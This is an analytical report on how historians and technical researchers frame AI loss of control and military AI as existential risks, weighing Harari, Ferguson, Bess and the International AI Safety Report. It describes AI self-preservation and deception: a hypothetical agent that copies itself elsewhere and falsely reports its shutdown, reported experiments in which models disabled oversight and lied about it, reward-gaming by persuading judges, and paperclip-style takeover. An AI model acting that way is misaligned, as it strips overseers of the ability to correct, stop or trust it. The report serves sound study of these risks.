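# How historians, political scientists and technical researchers frame loss of control and military use of AI as existential risks

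## Existential risk, loss of control and military use: the basic ideas

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or permanently wreck humanity's prospects. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) traces this worry to the novelist Samuel Butler, who alluded in 1863 to machines dominating humanity, and then to the mathematicians Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good, who wrote about it in the 1950s and 1960s.

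Current warnings about AI mostly concern the dangers of loss of control and military use. Loss of control means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control. Military use means anything that armed forces do with AI, from planning supply routes to firing weapons. Historians, political scientists and computer scientists write about both, often using the same words for different things. "Loss of control" has no settled definition, and in defence documents it can mean an enemy gaining control of a weapon, as Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) found.

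### Existential and global catastrophic risk

Much of this literature uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", quoted from his book in the forum post *Are existential risks just about humanity*. An existential risk is a risk that threatens such destruction. Extinction is the most obvious way to lose that potential. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) adds an unrecoverable collapse of civilization and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives but stays stuck in a terrible form.

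Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, points out that extinction alone cannot be what makes an event a catastrophe, since humanity will die out at some point whatever happens, if only because the universe will eventually run down. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, quoted in Pielke's *Global Existential Risks*, nevertheless defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. A US official using this definition and a philosopher using a broader one could therefore agree on every fact about a permanent dictatorship and still disagree about whether it is existential.

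In this report, a global catastrophic risk is a risk of very great worldwide harm from which humanity could still recover. The review article *Extinction of the human species* notes that the term has no single precise definition, and it counts extinction among the possible results of a global catastrophe.

The Black Death was not an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, because humanity recovered. In a passage reprinted on the blog page *Existential risk and future of humanity* (2020), Ord estimates that the plague killed between 5% and 14% of the world's people, and between a quarter and half of all Europeans, in six years. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, lists a "stable, global authoritarian regime" among its dangers. Such a regime might kill far fewer people than the plague did,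 but it would still be existential in Ord's sense if it could never end, because the test is permanence, and the death toll is a poor guide to that. The test also makes evidence hard to find, since there is no past case to study.

### Active and passive loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, distinguishes two kinds of loss of control. In the active kind, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human oversight, for instance by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down. In the passive kind, people delegate important decisions to systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to oversee properly, or they trust the systems so much that they stop overseeing them.

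As an example of active loss of control, suppose a company gives an AI agent full access to its computing centre and tells it to finish a long research project. Halfway through, the engineers decide to replace it. A shutdown would leave the project unfinished, so the agent copies itself to rented servers elsewhere and tells the engineers that the shutdown worked. Most goals are harder to achieve while an overseer can interfere, so a system that is good at pursuing goals has an incentive to escape oversight whatever its goal is, even if it has no malice or will to live. The *International AI Safety Report* uses the line "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead" to illustrate that even a machine whose only aim is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being shut down.

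The agent in the story is misaligned, meaning it tends to act against the intentions of its developers, its users or society. Some mathematical models suggest that a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals would usually behave like this. But the report treats these models with caution. Some of the key ones falsely assume that every way a system might generalise from its training is equally likely, and they rely on the notion of a system's "goals", which researchers can't yet observe directly.

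Passive loss of control can happen without any machine disobeying an order. For example, two rival states might both use AI in their air-defence commands to recommend when to fire. At first, officers check every recommendation. But the system is usually right, officers who overrule it usually turn out to be wrong, and the other side's system reacts within seconds. A few years later, officers still have to approve each recommendation, but they haven't rejected one in months.

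The report discusses two pressures that drive that scenario. One is automation bias, people's habit of relying complacently on an automated system's recommendations, and researchers have recorded many cases of it. The other is competition, which can push companies and governments to delegate more than they otherwise would. Individual complacency is still far short of a whole society losing control, though, and the report acknowledged that passive scenarios had received particularly limited study.

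Researchers have mostly concentrated on active loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) narrows the subject further, to systems that seek power when nobody intended them to, on the grounds that a system that resists correction is much harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. That seems right, but passive loss of control may also be hard to undo, since a state that has let a machine make its decisions for twenty years may have nobody left who knows how to make them.

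Neither kind of loss of control has to end in catastrophe, since the term describes a way things go wrong and leaves open how bad the result would be. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the analogy of computer viruses, which have long spread in large numbers and almost irreversibly, yet the internet still works.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

In 2019 it was common to divide the risks of AI into misuse, where people use AI unethically, most clearly when they mean harm, and accidents, where AI systems behave in ways nobody intended. In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued that this division draws attention to the last step before the harm, either the person who abused the technology or the machine that failed, and that much of the danger comes from earlier causes. They proposed a third category, structural risk, for harm that arises from incentives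 and competition without a single malicious user or faulty machine.

Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent interpretation, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilization, which helped turn a crisis into a general war. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but if this interpretation is right, the trains contributed to a disaster while running exactly as their designers intended. As a rough test, a risk is structural if the danger would stay about the same even if one person behaved better, for example if an engineer were more careful or a user less vicious.

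Loss of control can be an accident, misuse or a structural risk. The active kind is usually an accident, because the developers wanted one behaviour and got another, but it can also be misuse. The *International AI Safety Report* raises the possibility that a single motivated person with a sufficiently capable system could instruct it to resist all interference and ignore any later orders. The passive kind is largely structural, since each air-defence command in the example above would take a risk if it went back to slow human checks while its rival did not.

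Military use falls under all three headings because they sort harms by how they come about, not by who is using the AI. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention fears that advances in drones, navigation and target recognition could produce a mobile improvised bomb. An armed group that sent one into a crowd would be misusing AI. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) lists weapons platforms among the systems that could be crippled if machine learning failed unpredictably, and such a failure would be an accident.

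The structural case concerns nuclear deterrence, which depends on a secure second strike, the ability to hit back after absorbing an attack. If AI became good enough at finding hidden missiles and submarines in sensor data, a state might fear losing its weapons before it could fire them, and in a crisis it would be under pressure to escalate first. The war that followed might not involve any AI weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves say that the plausibility of this scenario remains to be seen.

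The categories also overlap. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who said that the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and their machine speed put it at a disadvantage. If it fielded a weapon for that reason and the weapon malfunctioned, the malfunction would be an accident with a structural cause. Negligence is also hard to classify. In the online discussion *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one participant places negligent but unintended harm somewhere between accident and misuse. The researcher Rohin Shah replies that people happily call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. The disagreement is partly about wording, but the word "accident" can excuse a careless developer or army.

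Barnett and Scher divide the risks differently, listing war between great powers as a separate danger alongside loss of control, misuse and authoritarian lock-in. This makes war harder to overlook, but a faulty weapon in a small conflict does not clearly fit any of the four categories.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

Ord thinks of an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event", the moment when humanity fails. Kasirzadeh, a philosopher, calls the AI version of this view the decisive hypothesis, and argues that it leaves out a second way AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

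The standard example of the decisive route is the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment popularized by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Someone tells a superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) to make as many paperclips as possible. It can make more if it stays switched on and gains resources, so it eliminates the people who might deactivate it and turns whatever it can reach into paperclips. In Kasirzadeh's analysis, extra computing power makes it easier for the AI to acquire still more resources, and nothing in the world's economy or infrastructure counteracts this.

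On the accumulative route, smaller harms from many AI systems build up and interact without any such machine. They weaken a society's ability to absorb shocks until one more shock brings an irreversible collapse. In Kasirzadeh's scenario for 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fakes and tailored propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and both democracies and dictatorships keep their citizens under mass surveillance. Then an AI-driven cyberattack takes down power grids on three continents. A sturdier world might get through the attack, but in this one the already shaky markets crash, people who no longer believe official sources riot, and governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, possibly fought with AI weapons that no law limits.

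Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before and humanity carried on, and replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier one, citing how quickly COVID-19 went from a regional outbreak to a worldwide economic disruption. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks now travel fast. But to support the existential claim, the damage must also be permanent, and the pandemic is much weaker evidence for that because economies and supply chains largely recovered. Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker reading of the hypothesis, in which the accumulated harm is catastrophic but not existential, and this is easier to defend. The stronger reading rests on a thought experiment, which Kasirzadeh wants to test and refine with simulations.

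To prevent a decisive catastrophe, Kasirzadeh recommends central control of advanced AI development, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. For an accumulative catastrophe, Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators track risks to the whole banking system.

The distinction between decisive and accumulative risk concerns how a catastrophe unfolds, while the distinction between active and passive loss of control concerns whether AI systems resist their overseers. Decisive risk often goes with active loss of control, and accumulative risk with passive, but not always. The two air-defence commands lost control passively, over years, and the result could still be a war that starts in an afternoon.

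### Framing and the four questions

A writer has to choose among these ways of describing a danger, and the choice affects what readers conclude. Communication scholars call this framing. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) defines it as picking out certain aspects of a subject and making them more noticeable to an audience than the rest. A frame can do up to four things: define a problem, diagnose its causes, pass moral judgement and suggest a remedy.

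The effect can be large even when the facts stay the same. Entman cites an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a disease expected to kill 600 people and offered a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. 72% of participants chose the certain option when it was described as saving 200 people, but 22% chose it when the same option was described as letting 400 people die. Political scientists study an especially powerful kind of framing called securitization, in which an issue comes to be seen as a security threat that justifies exceptional measures.

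Entman's scheme, with one change, yields four questions to ask of any warning about AI: what its author fears, who or what causes the danger, what counts as evidence, and what remedy follows. The question about evidence replaces the one about moral judgement, because almost everyone in these debates agrees that extinction would be bad. They disagree mainly over whether a laboratory test, a historical parallel or an expert's forecast should convince anybody that it might happen.

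A fatal crash involving one of Uber's self-driving cars in early 2018 shows how much the answers can differ. Commentators first blamed a brittle vision system. On that account, the danger is bad software, the evidence is in the sensor data, and the remedy is better engineering. Zwetsloot and Dafoe emphasize the company's decisions instead. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned that system off because they feared an oversensitive brake would make their car look bad next to competitors'. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit. On this account, the danger comes from career and market pressure, the evidence is in the company's decisions, and the remedy is regulation and legal liability.

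## Three historians: Harari, Ferguson and Bess

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari sees the machine itself as the cause of the coming danger, whereas both explanations of the Uber crash attribute the crash to people. In *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks from the Stone Age to AI, and in many talks since, he has argued that AI differs from every earlier technology because it can make its own decisions.

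Niall Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, attacked Harari's *Nexus* in print but has become about as alarmed as Harari, though mostly about other things. Michael Bess, a historian at Vanderbilt University, discussed AI alongside nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change in a 2022 book. All three draw their evidence from the human past rather than from experiments on AI systems, so their arguments depend heavily on how well the past can guide us about machines without precedent.

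Harari has ties to the specialist field. He began as a historian of medieval warfare but is now a distinguished research fellow at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. He also co-authored "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a 2024 paper in *Science*, with Bengio and other leading AI researchers. He shares many of the specialists' conclusions but reaches them through his own reasoning.

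### Harari's argument from language

Harari summarized the argument at Davos, in the World Economic Forum's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He said that a knife is a tool because its owner decides whether to cut salad or commit murder with it, and he compared AI to a knife that can make that decision itself. He added that AI can also invent new kinds of knives, as well as new music, medicine and money. In Jiménez Barca's interview *Yuval Noah Harari* (2026), his example of such invention is Google's program AlphaGo, which beat the world champion at the board game Go in 2016 by finding a new way to play.

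Harari argues that humans took over the world because words let thousands of strangers cooperate. Engineers can make weapons, but somebody has to persuade soldiers to form an army, and that takes an ideology or a religion. Laws, books and the religions based on books are also made of words. If thinking means putting words in order, AI already does it better than many people. Harari concludes that "anything made of words will be taken over by AI".

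None of this requires violence. Harari imagines an investor choosing between a human adviser with a sympathetic life story and an AI adviser that has no emotions but gives better advice. Most investors would presumably choose the AI. If enough of them do, AI systems could come to run a financial system too complex for any human brain, and politicians would preside over an economy that nobody understands. Harari ended by asking the leaders in the room whether their countries would recognise AI systems as legal persons. He said that bots have acted as persons on social media for a decade, and that in another ten years it will be too late to decide whether they should do so in markets, courts and churches.

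Harari's argument is weakest where it moves from producing words to having authority. A court judgment binds people because a judge issued it and the police will enforce it, not because it is well written. A searchable database can already hold more Jewish texts than any rabbi remembers, but congregations still want a rabbi. For AI to take over the law, people would have to make it a judge, or follow its advice so routinely that the judge's signature became a formality. Harari may see this, since legal personhood would give AI some of the standing that eloquence alone can't.

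An earlier version of the argument, which Harari published in *The Economist* in April 2023, put more weight on persuasion. He argued that AI could mass-produce fake news and the scriptures of new cults, and could form intimate relationships with people to change their views. When the economist Pierre Lemieux discussed the essay on Econlib, one reader objected that millions of people already write political text for free, and that attention is scarce, not text. Another answered that text-message scammers already spend weeks chatting with a victim to build trust, and that chatbots could do this better without the labour. The reply seems right, since patient, personal attention that takes little human labour is new, but it supports a claim about fraud and propaganda and doesn't show that AI could take over a religion.

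### Which loss of control this is

Harari mainly describes what the *International AI Safety Report* calls passive loss of control. IsraelInfo's *Юваль Ной Харари*, a Russian-language news item from October 2026, reports him as saying that the threat is people ending up in roughly the position of livestock, not thinking robots shooting them in the streets.

He also borrows from the active kind. In the World Economic Forum talk he said that AI agents can acquire a will to survive and have learned to lie, and that four billion years of evolution show that anything that wants to survive learns to manipulate. The technical argument about the coffee-fetching machine is stronger because it doesn't depend on a will to survive. Evolution is also a doubtful guide here, since developers choose which behaviour to reward in an AI system and no one made that choice in evolution.

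It isn't clear that Harari expects extinction. Taylor (2023), in *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*, presented a talk Harari gave in London as a warning that AI could wipe humanity out, but the words Taylor quotes are about "the end of the period dominated by human beings", which humanity might well outlive. Losing that dominance would still be an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense if people could never regain control. In The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), an edited conversation from October 2026, Harari says "Fascism isn’t the worst-case scenario. Fascism is still human." He seems to consider this loss of control worse than any human tyranny.

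In the same conversation he said that people are still in control, but that nobody knows how long they have left to act. His main reason for thinking they could lose control is that there is no known example of a less intelligent entity controlling a more intelligent one. Chickens, for example, don't control humans. This is a weak inductive argument, and technical researchers would want to know what particular systems can do and how they behave. Chickens didn't design humans, choose what humans learned or have a way to switch them off. Among people, patients can dismiss surgeons and ministers can overrule physicists, because law and money give them power that doesn't depend on being more intelligent. Such arrangements might not survive a very wide gap in intelligence, but the chicken example isn't evidence either way, because chickens never had such arrangements with humans.

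Harari says fairly little about weapons that choose their own targets. He told Jiménez Barca that a drone with AI could decide which building to crash into, and that an AI weapon could invent a previously unknown weapon. The drone illustrates what he means by an agent, but a drone that hits the wrong building is an accident or a crime, and the world recovers from it. To show how such weapons could lead to catastrophe, Harari would need something like the two air-defence commands that stopped checking their machines, or a reason to think the invented weapon would be far worse than existing ones. He sketches the second possibility but doesn't develop it.

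### Is AI a tool or an agent?

Harari uses this distinction to argue that an old safeguard has gone. Nuclear energy can't decide whether to power a city or destroy it, so restraining the people in charge of it also restrains the danger. That is no longer enough if the technology itself makes decisions. He is right that this is a change, and a system that finds its own way to a goal can surprise even a careful and decent user.

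The line between tool and agent is much less clear than the knife example implies. A landmine selects its victim with no operator present, but few people would call it an agent. A language model that only answers questions is close to a tool, while the same model with a bank account and instructions to make money is much closer to an agent. It is probably better to ask how many decisions a system makes between human checks, how varied they are and how well its makers can predict them. Harari's own wording has changed. According to Taylor, he called AI "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself" in 2023.

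Tools also constrain their users more than he implies, as the railway timetables for mobilization in 1914 suggest. Someone who thinks that a tool leaves its users free to choose will overlook structural risk.

Describing AI systems as agents can also excuse their owners. The Australian Book Review singles out an example from *Nexus*, an Iranian surveillance system that recognises the faces of women driving without headscarves and texts them a threat. Harari stresses that the message goes out within seconds, before any human could review it. But the system does what the Iranian government wants, and a human censor would presumably send the same message more slowly. The Harvard historian Jill Lepore focuses on the owners instead. Her new book, which she discusses in Hedges's *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026), is about a small Silicon Valley elite that wants to replace liberal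 democracy with automated systems. Someone who fears that elite would ask who owns an agent before asking what it might decide.

### Bombs, mercenaries and immigrants

Harari contrasts AI with the atom bomb, which could not decide anything. As he said in 2023, a human being decided to bomb Hiroshima. The comparison supports his claim that AI is dangerous in a new way, but it doesn't show that AI is more dangerous, because a weapon with no agency can still destroy a civilization if the people in charge of it misjudge a crisis.

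At Davos, Harari compared AI to mercenaries in early medieval Britain. In his story, which he treats as partly legend, a king of the Britons is losing to the Picts and Scots and hires Anglo-Saxon warriors to fight for him. The warriors win, notice that the country is rich and its people weak and divided, and take it. Harari argues that leaders understand this risk with human mercenaries but miss it when they plan to have AI fight their wars.

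Harari's story of the Anglo-Saxon mercenaries is a fair warning about depending on a force that one could not defeat. But the Anglo-Saxons had ambitions before anyone hired them, whereas an AI system's goals come from its training. The story is evidence about AI only if training produces anything like a wish for territory, and researchers disagree about whether it does. Harari also picked a case that ended in conquest. Many mercenaries took their pay and went home, and a single case can't show how often hiring them ends badly.

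Harari compares AI to immigration to address voters and politicians who already worry about borders. He says that millions of "AI immigrants" will arrive at the speed of light without visas. People fear that human immigrants will take jobs, change the culture and be politically disloyal. Harari doubts that this is true of all human immigrants but is certain that it is true of AI. The comparison is meant to make AI a question of sovereignty, which a country can settle by law before AI is everywhere, and it works quite well for that purpose.

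The immigrant comparison works against Harari's main argument, however. He expects the AI immigrants to be loyal to a corporation or government across the ocean, most probably in the United States or China. If so, somebody does control them, and the danger is foreign power, whereas the mercenaries were a threat because they obeyed nobody. Both dangers could be real for different systems, but they need different remedies. A country could deal with foreign control by building its own AI, but that would make the risk of AI obeying nobody worse.

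Harari's best historical argument is that people adapt badly to new technology, a claim on which there is a long record and which doesn't depend on AI agents. Critics say that earlier alarms about steam engines and aeroplanes came to nothing, and he concedes that things turned out all right in the end. But in Taylor's report he adds that industrial societies first went through a century or more of failed experiments, including European imperialism, communism and Nazism, and that humanity may not survive another round. His argument is closer to Kasirzadeh's accumulative route than to a machine uprising.

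Harari's proposed remedies are modest compared with his warnings. In 2023 he proposed denying bots freedom of speech, banning AI systems from passing as humans and taxing large AI investments to pay for regulation. In his *Economist* essay he also proposed an AI equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration. Lemieux replied on Econlib that a state with control over AI might use it against disobedient citizens. In October 2026 Harari still opposed a general halt to AI, because it can do so much good in medicine and transport, but he told the audience in The Nerve's conversation that he wants governments and companies to stop the race to superintelligence.

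### Ferguson's aliens

Ferguson (2023) wrote *The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them* in response to Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had argued in *Time* that a superhumanly smart AI, built under anything like present conditions, would most likely kill everyone on Earth, and called for a complete global moratorium. Ferguson looked for precedents for such a moratorium. In 1946 the United States proposed to internationalize nuclear research under the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union rejected it and an arms race followed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force only in 1970. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in 1975, but the Soviets continued their biological weapons programme.

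Ferguson concluded that the six-month pause that Elon Musk and thousands of others had just petitioned for would achieve little, and that Yudkowsky's freeze had about as much chance of success as the Baruch Plan. He also observed that AI is harder to stop than the bomb because private companies do most of the research. By the count he cites, they had produced 32 significant machine-learning models, compared with three from universities.

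Ferguson then changed the analogy, comparing language models to the Trisolarans, the invaders in Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest*. He called the models "inhuman intelligence" because they sound human without being human. In the novel, every civilization puts survival first and expands, but the amount of matter in the universe stays constant. No civilization can trust another's intentions, so each has to destroy the others before they destroy it. This reasoning applies to creatures that need somewhere to live, and Ferguson offers no reason to think that language models are in that position.

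In 2023, Ferguson mostly feared what people would do with AI. Language models, he wrote, could mimic humans well enough to drive them "individually insane and collectively into civil war". He thought people were more likely to tear themselves apart by using such models for bad ends than GPT-5 was to "decide" to wipe them out. This is a fear of misuse, with AI as the tool, and is nearly the reverse of Harari's position. Yet a few paragraphs earlier Ferguson had suggested that a model fed on warnings about climate change might see getting rid of humans as the obvious solution, which would be active loss of control, and he never chose between the two.

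In support of the first, he cited a Belgian father of two who killed himself after weeks of talking to a chatbot about the climate, but one death is slight evidence for a risk of civil war. He also predicted that deepfakes would flood the 2024 US election, which Harari had pointed to as well. Deepfakes did circulate, but nobody has shown that they changed the result.

### The review of *Nexus*

Five months after that essay, Harari told his London audience that an alien species was coming from California. Because the two men share this image, Ferguson's later review of *Nexus* is a little surprising. Ferguson (2025), in *The Doom Nexus*, calls Harari a "prophet of the End Times" whose alarm about AI rests on "shallow scholarship". He considers Harari's first bestseller, *Sapiens*, potted history and the next book much the same with more prophecy, and he thinks the doom was what really sold.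 Reason's *The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari* criticizes *Nexus* more specifically, for hurrying to fit complex events into crisp episodes and passing over inconvenient details.

Doom does sell, but that has no bearing on whether the danger is real, and Ferguson himself published a book called *Doom* in 2021. The charge of shallow scholarship matters more. It weakens the parts of Harari's case that rest on history, such as the mercenary story. It also fits his remark to the London audience that imperialism, communism and Nazism "cost the lives of billions of people", which is far above any accepted death toll. It doesn't affect his claim about decision-making machines, because that claim is about computers and doesn't depend on his history being right.

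### What alarms Ferguson in 2026

By June 2026 Ferguson's main worry was war between states. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of American companies and one between the United States and China. Ferguson rejects the optimists' prediction that AI will make war less deadly, and points to Ukraine, where it has made drones more lethal. He thinks press reports almost certainly exaggerated what AI did in that year's US-Israeli war against Iran, but that the reports still frightened America's adversaries. China might decide to take control of Taiwan, which makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, before the American lead in AI becomes decisive.

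This is a structural risk. Ferguson also fears misuse, such as a criminal or rogue state designing a lethal virus with AI. He wants a binding agreement among AI companies to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public, and an arms control agreement between Washington and Beijing.

In *Elon’s Favorite Sci-Fi Prophet Was Wrong*, Ferguson (2026) also attacks Musk's utopian forecast of an age in which AI gives everyone whatever they can think of. He argues that it depends on AI producing limitless abundance and having the same priorities as people, and he finds both very unlikely.

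In September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed that development should slow down, and Ferguson distrusted the sudden consensus. In *AIpocalypse Now*, Ferguson (2026) asked five chatbots how likely AI was to kill all humans within a decade. Grok's answer was about 2%, Kimi's 1–5%, Claude's well under 5% and ChatGPT's about 10%, while Gemini declined to give a figure of its own. Ferguson sums this up as the models admitting that the probability is between below 10% and above 50%. But the only figure above 50% came from Gemini's description of what some researchers believe. A chatbot's estimate also mostly repeats what people have written, so the answers are hardly independent of one another.

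His argument is better supported when he tells readers to look beyond such numbers and the companies' own predictions to recent evidence of what the models can do in pursuit of an objective. This brings him much closer to Harari's view of AI as an agent than anything he emphasized in 2023.

### Historical analogy as evidence

A writer who argues from historical analogy infers that, because two situations share some features, the later one may turn out as the earlier one did. The argument fails if the shared features did not cause the earlier outcome. It is also weak if the writer has picked one case when many similar ones ended differently.

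Ferguson chairs a Hoover working group on applied history, which uses the past to advise on present policy, and his June paper is a good test of the method. It borrows a comparison from the historian Matthew Lowenstein, who asked whether humans are about to become like horses. Britain had about 3.3 million horses in 1911. By 1965 only 21,000 still worked on its farms, a decline Ferguson gives as 98%. That percentage must refer to farm horses alone, because a fall from 3.3 million to 21,000 would be more than 99%. American farm horses fell from roughly 20 million to 1.6 million by 1974. Ferguson observes that engines caused the horse population to collapse rather than leaving horses unemployed.

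The comparison illustrates how a stronger party may stop looking after a weaker one it no longer needs. But horse numbers fell because people controlled their breeding and had less reason to breed them. Humans have children for their own reasons, own the land, make the laws and build the machines. The analogy would hold only after humans had lost these powers, so it can describe life after a loss of control but can't show that one is coming.

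The nuclear comparisons are stronger, though unevenly so. Ferguson likens the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, though he calls the analogy imperfect. (Garton Ash (2026) also refers to this period in the title *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*) Ferguson notes that the Soviets were not ready to discuss arms limits until they had caught up. By that precedent, China, which is behind in AI, would refuse to talk now. But Ferguson argues that China needs an agreement because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. He may be right, but his case then rests on his reading of China's interests, and the precedent is against him.

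He also cites the world's roughly 12,300 nuclear warheads and only 436 working reactors as a sign of what people do with a powerful discovery. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because a single reactor can supply a large city with electricity.

The Baruch Plan is better evidence than the horses or the aliens because it shows how rival governments reacted when asked to give up a decisive weapon, and governments are still rivals today. The same goes for Harari's point about the painful adjustment to industry. Precedents are most useful when they describe people, companies and states, which still exist. They provide very little evidence about what a machine would want. This distinction also eases a tension in Harari, who insists that the world has never seen anything like AI but uses the Anglo-Saxons as a precedent.

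In August 2026 Ferguson went further, writing that history was "pretty much dead" as a guide because no earlier invention could have replaced humans altogether. He turned to science fiction instead. Fiction is useful for imagining outcomes nobody had considered, but it is weaker evidence than history because a novelist can choose the ending.

### Bess and the four dangers

In *Planet in Peril* (2022), Bess uses the past mainly to argue for hope. He treats climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and advanced AI as the four greatest dangers before 2100, and argues that each needs a global response. Grouping them makes political sense, because an institution that can inspect missile sites or laboratories might learn to inspect computing centres. But the evidence for the four is far from equal. For AI, Bess relies on expert warnings, whereas scientists can measure warming, about 13,000 nuclear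 weapons existed when he wrote, and Covid-19 had just shown what even a relatively mild pandemic can do.

Bess distinguished tools from agents two years before *Nexus*, but counted fewer AI systems as agents than Harari does. In the chapter *Controlling Things Versus Controlling Agents*, Bess (2022) describes the "narrow" AI of the day as easy to control. Bess expected control to become difficult with artificial general intelligence, machines with many human-like capabilities that would act as agents. For Harari, every AI is already an agent. Bess's version is more careful because it ties agency to what a machine can do, but it has dated faster because companies now sell systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

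His technical remedy comes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who calls it "humble AI". Designers would tell a machine to satisfy human preferences, rather than give it a specific goal, and would make sure it could never be completely certain what those preferences are. This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to let people stop it. In a made-up example, a robot is about to throw away some papers. It estimates a 60% chance that its owner wants them gone, in which case throwing them out would gain 10 points, and a 40% chance that they matter, in which case it would lose 10. Going ahead is worth 2 points on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot lets the owner stop it, the owner will do so only if the papers matter, which raises the average to 6 points, so the robot does better by leaving its off switch alone.

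The gain disappears if the robot becomes certain, and it shrinks if the owner often makes mistakes. It is also unclear whose preferences should count when people disagree, which matters for a machine that serves a government or an army. Still, this remedy, which came from a specialist, is the only one the three historians propose that would change how the machine itself works.

Bess's political remedies are much larger. He wants to expand the United Nations Security Council, abolish the veto, weight countries' votes by population and economic power, and create a collective military force to deal with states that cheat. National governments would keep most of their work, and the UN would coordinate the regulation of dangerous technologies. To show that this is possible, he points to Western Europe, which went from the ruins of the Second World War to a partial union under the Maastricht Treaty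 of 1992. He also cites the Cold War, in which two bitter enemies avoided war with each other and by the 1980s had accepted limited inspections of each other's military sites.

Ferguson, discussing the same Cold War as Bess, points to a plan rejected in 1946 and a near-catastrophe over Cuba in 1962. Both accounts are accurate. Bess's is better evidence that enemies can eventually agree, while Ferguson's better shows how long that takes and how dangerous the wait can be.

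The main problem with Bess's plan for AI is how long it would take. Western Europe needed about four decades of small steps, and Bess expects a reformed UN around 2100 and sketches a global government for 2150. That pace might suit an institution meant to last for centuries. But if superintelligence arrives in the next decade or two, any of the Security Council's five permanent members, including the United States and China, will still be able to block its response.

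## Technical researchers: the International AI Safety Report 2026 and the views around it

The pace of Bess's reforms matters only if AI systems could escape human control within a few decades, which the historical record can't settle. Technical researchers study the question more directly, by giving AI systems tasks and recording what the systems do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) gathered the results in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of the review that separated active from passive loss of control.

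World leaders asked for the series at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023. Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, including a writing team of over 30. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of an advisory panel. The report lists China, India and Ukraine among those that nominated members, but not the United States. The writers took comments on drafts from the panel and from companies whose products the report assesses, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but had the final say. They make no policy recommendations.

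The contributors disagree with one another. The writing group included Kasirzadeh, who developed the accumulative hypothesis, and Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton computer scientist who thinks AI will turn out to be a fairly ordinary technology. Kapoor's co-author Arvind Narayanan was a senior adviser, as was Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to warn freely about AI. According to a disclaimer, the text doesn't necessarily represent the views of any of them, or even Bengio's. The report is therefore more useful for learning what such people can agree on than what any one of them fears.

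### Loss of control and its three conditions

In the International AI Safety Report 2026, Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The requirement about regaining control excludes most of what people complain about. A chatbot that temporarily ignores its instructions, for example, has malfunctioned, and a separate chapter on reliability covers such cases. The executive summary's wording, "no clear path to regaining control", is slightly looser and could cover a situation that people later find a way out of. The chapter on loss of control is about its active form, and the worst outcomes discussed there are the marginalisation and the extinction of humanity.

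Such a scenario requires an AI system that has sufficient capabilities, tends to use them harmfully, and operates in an environment that gives it the opportunity.

The report lists seven relevant capabilities, including deceiving people, making long plans and recognising when a test is under way. In one experiment, researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done when the researchers confronted them. In another, an AI system playing a game explained its silence by claiming it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

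Propensity is a separate matter, because a system could have all these abilities and never use them against anyone. It might use them because somebody ordered it to, or because its training went wrong. The report's simplest example of training going wrong is an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which always lay in the same place during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent went to the old spot. It had learned to go to a place rather than to fetch a coin, because the two had always coincided in training. In a more worrying case, developers used human feedback to improve a system's answers. The system became better at convincing the human judges that it was right, but it wasn't right more often.

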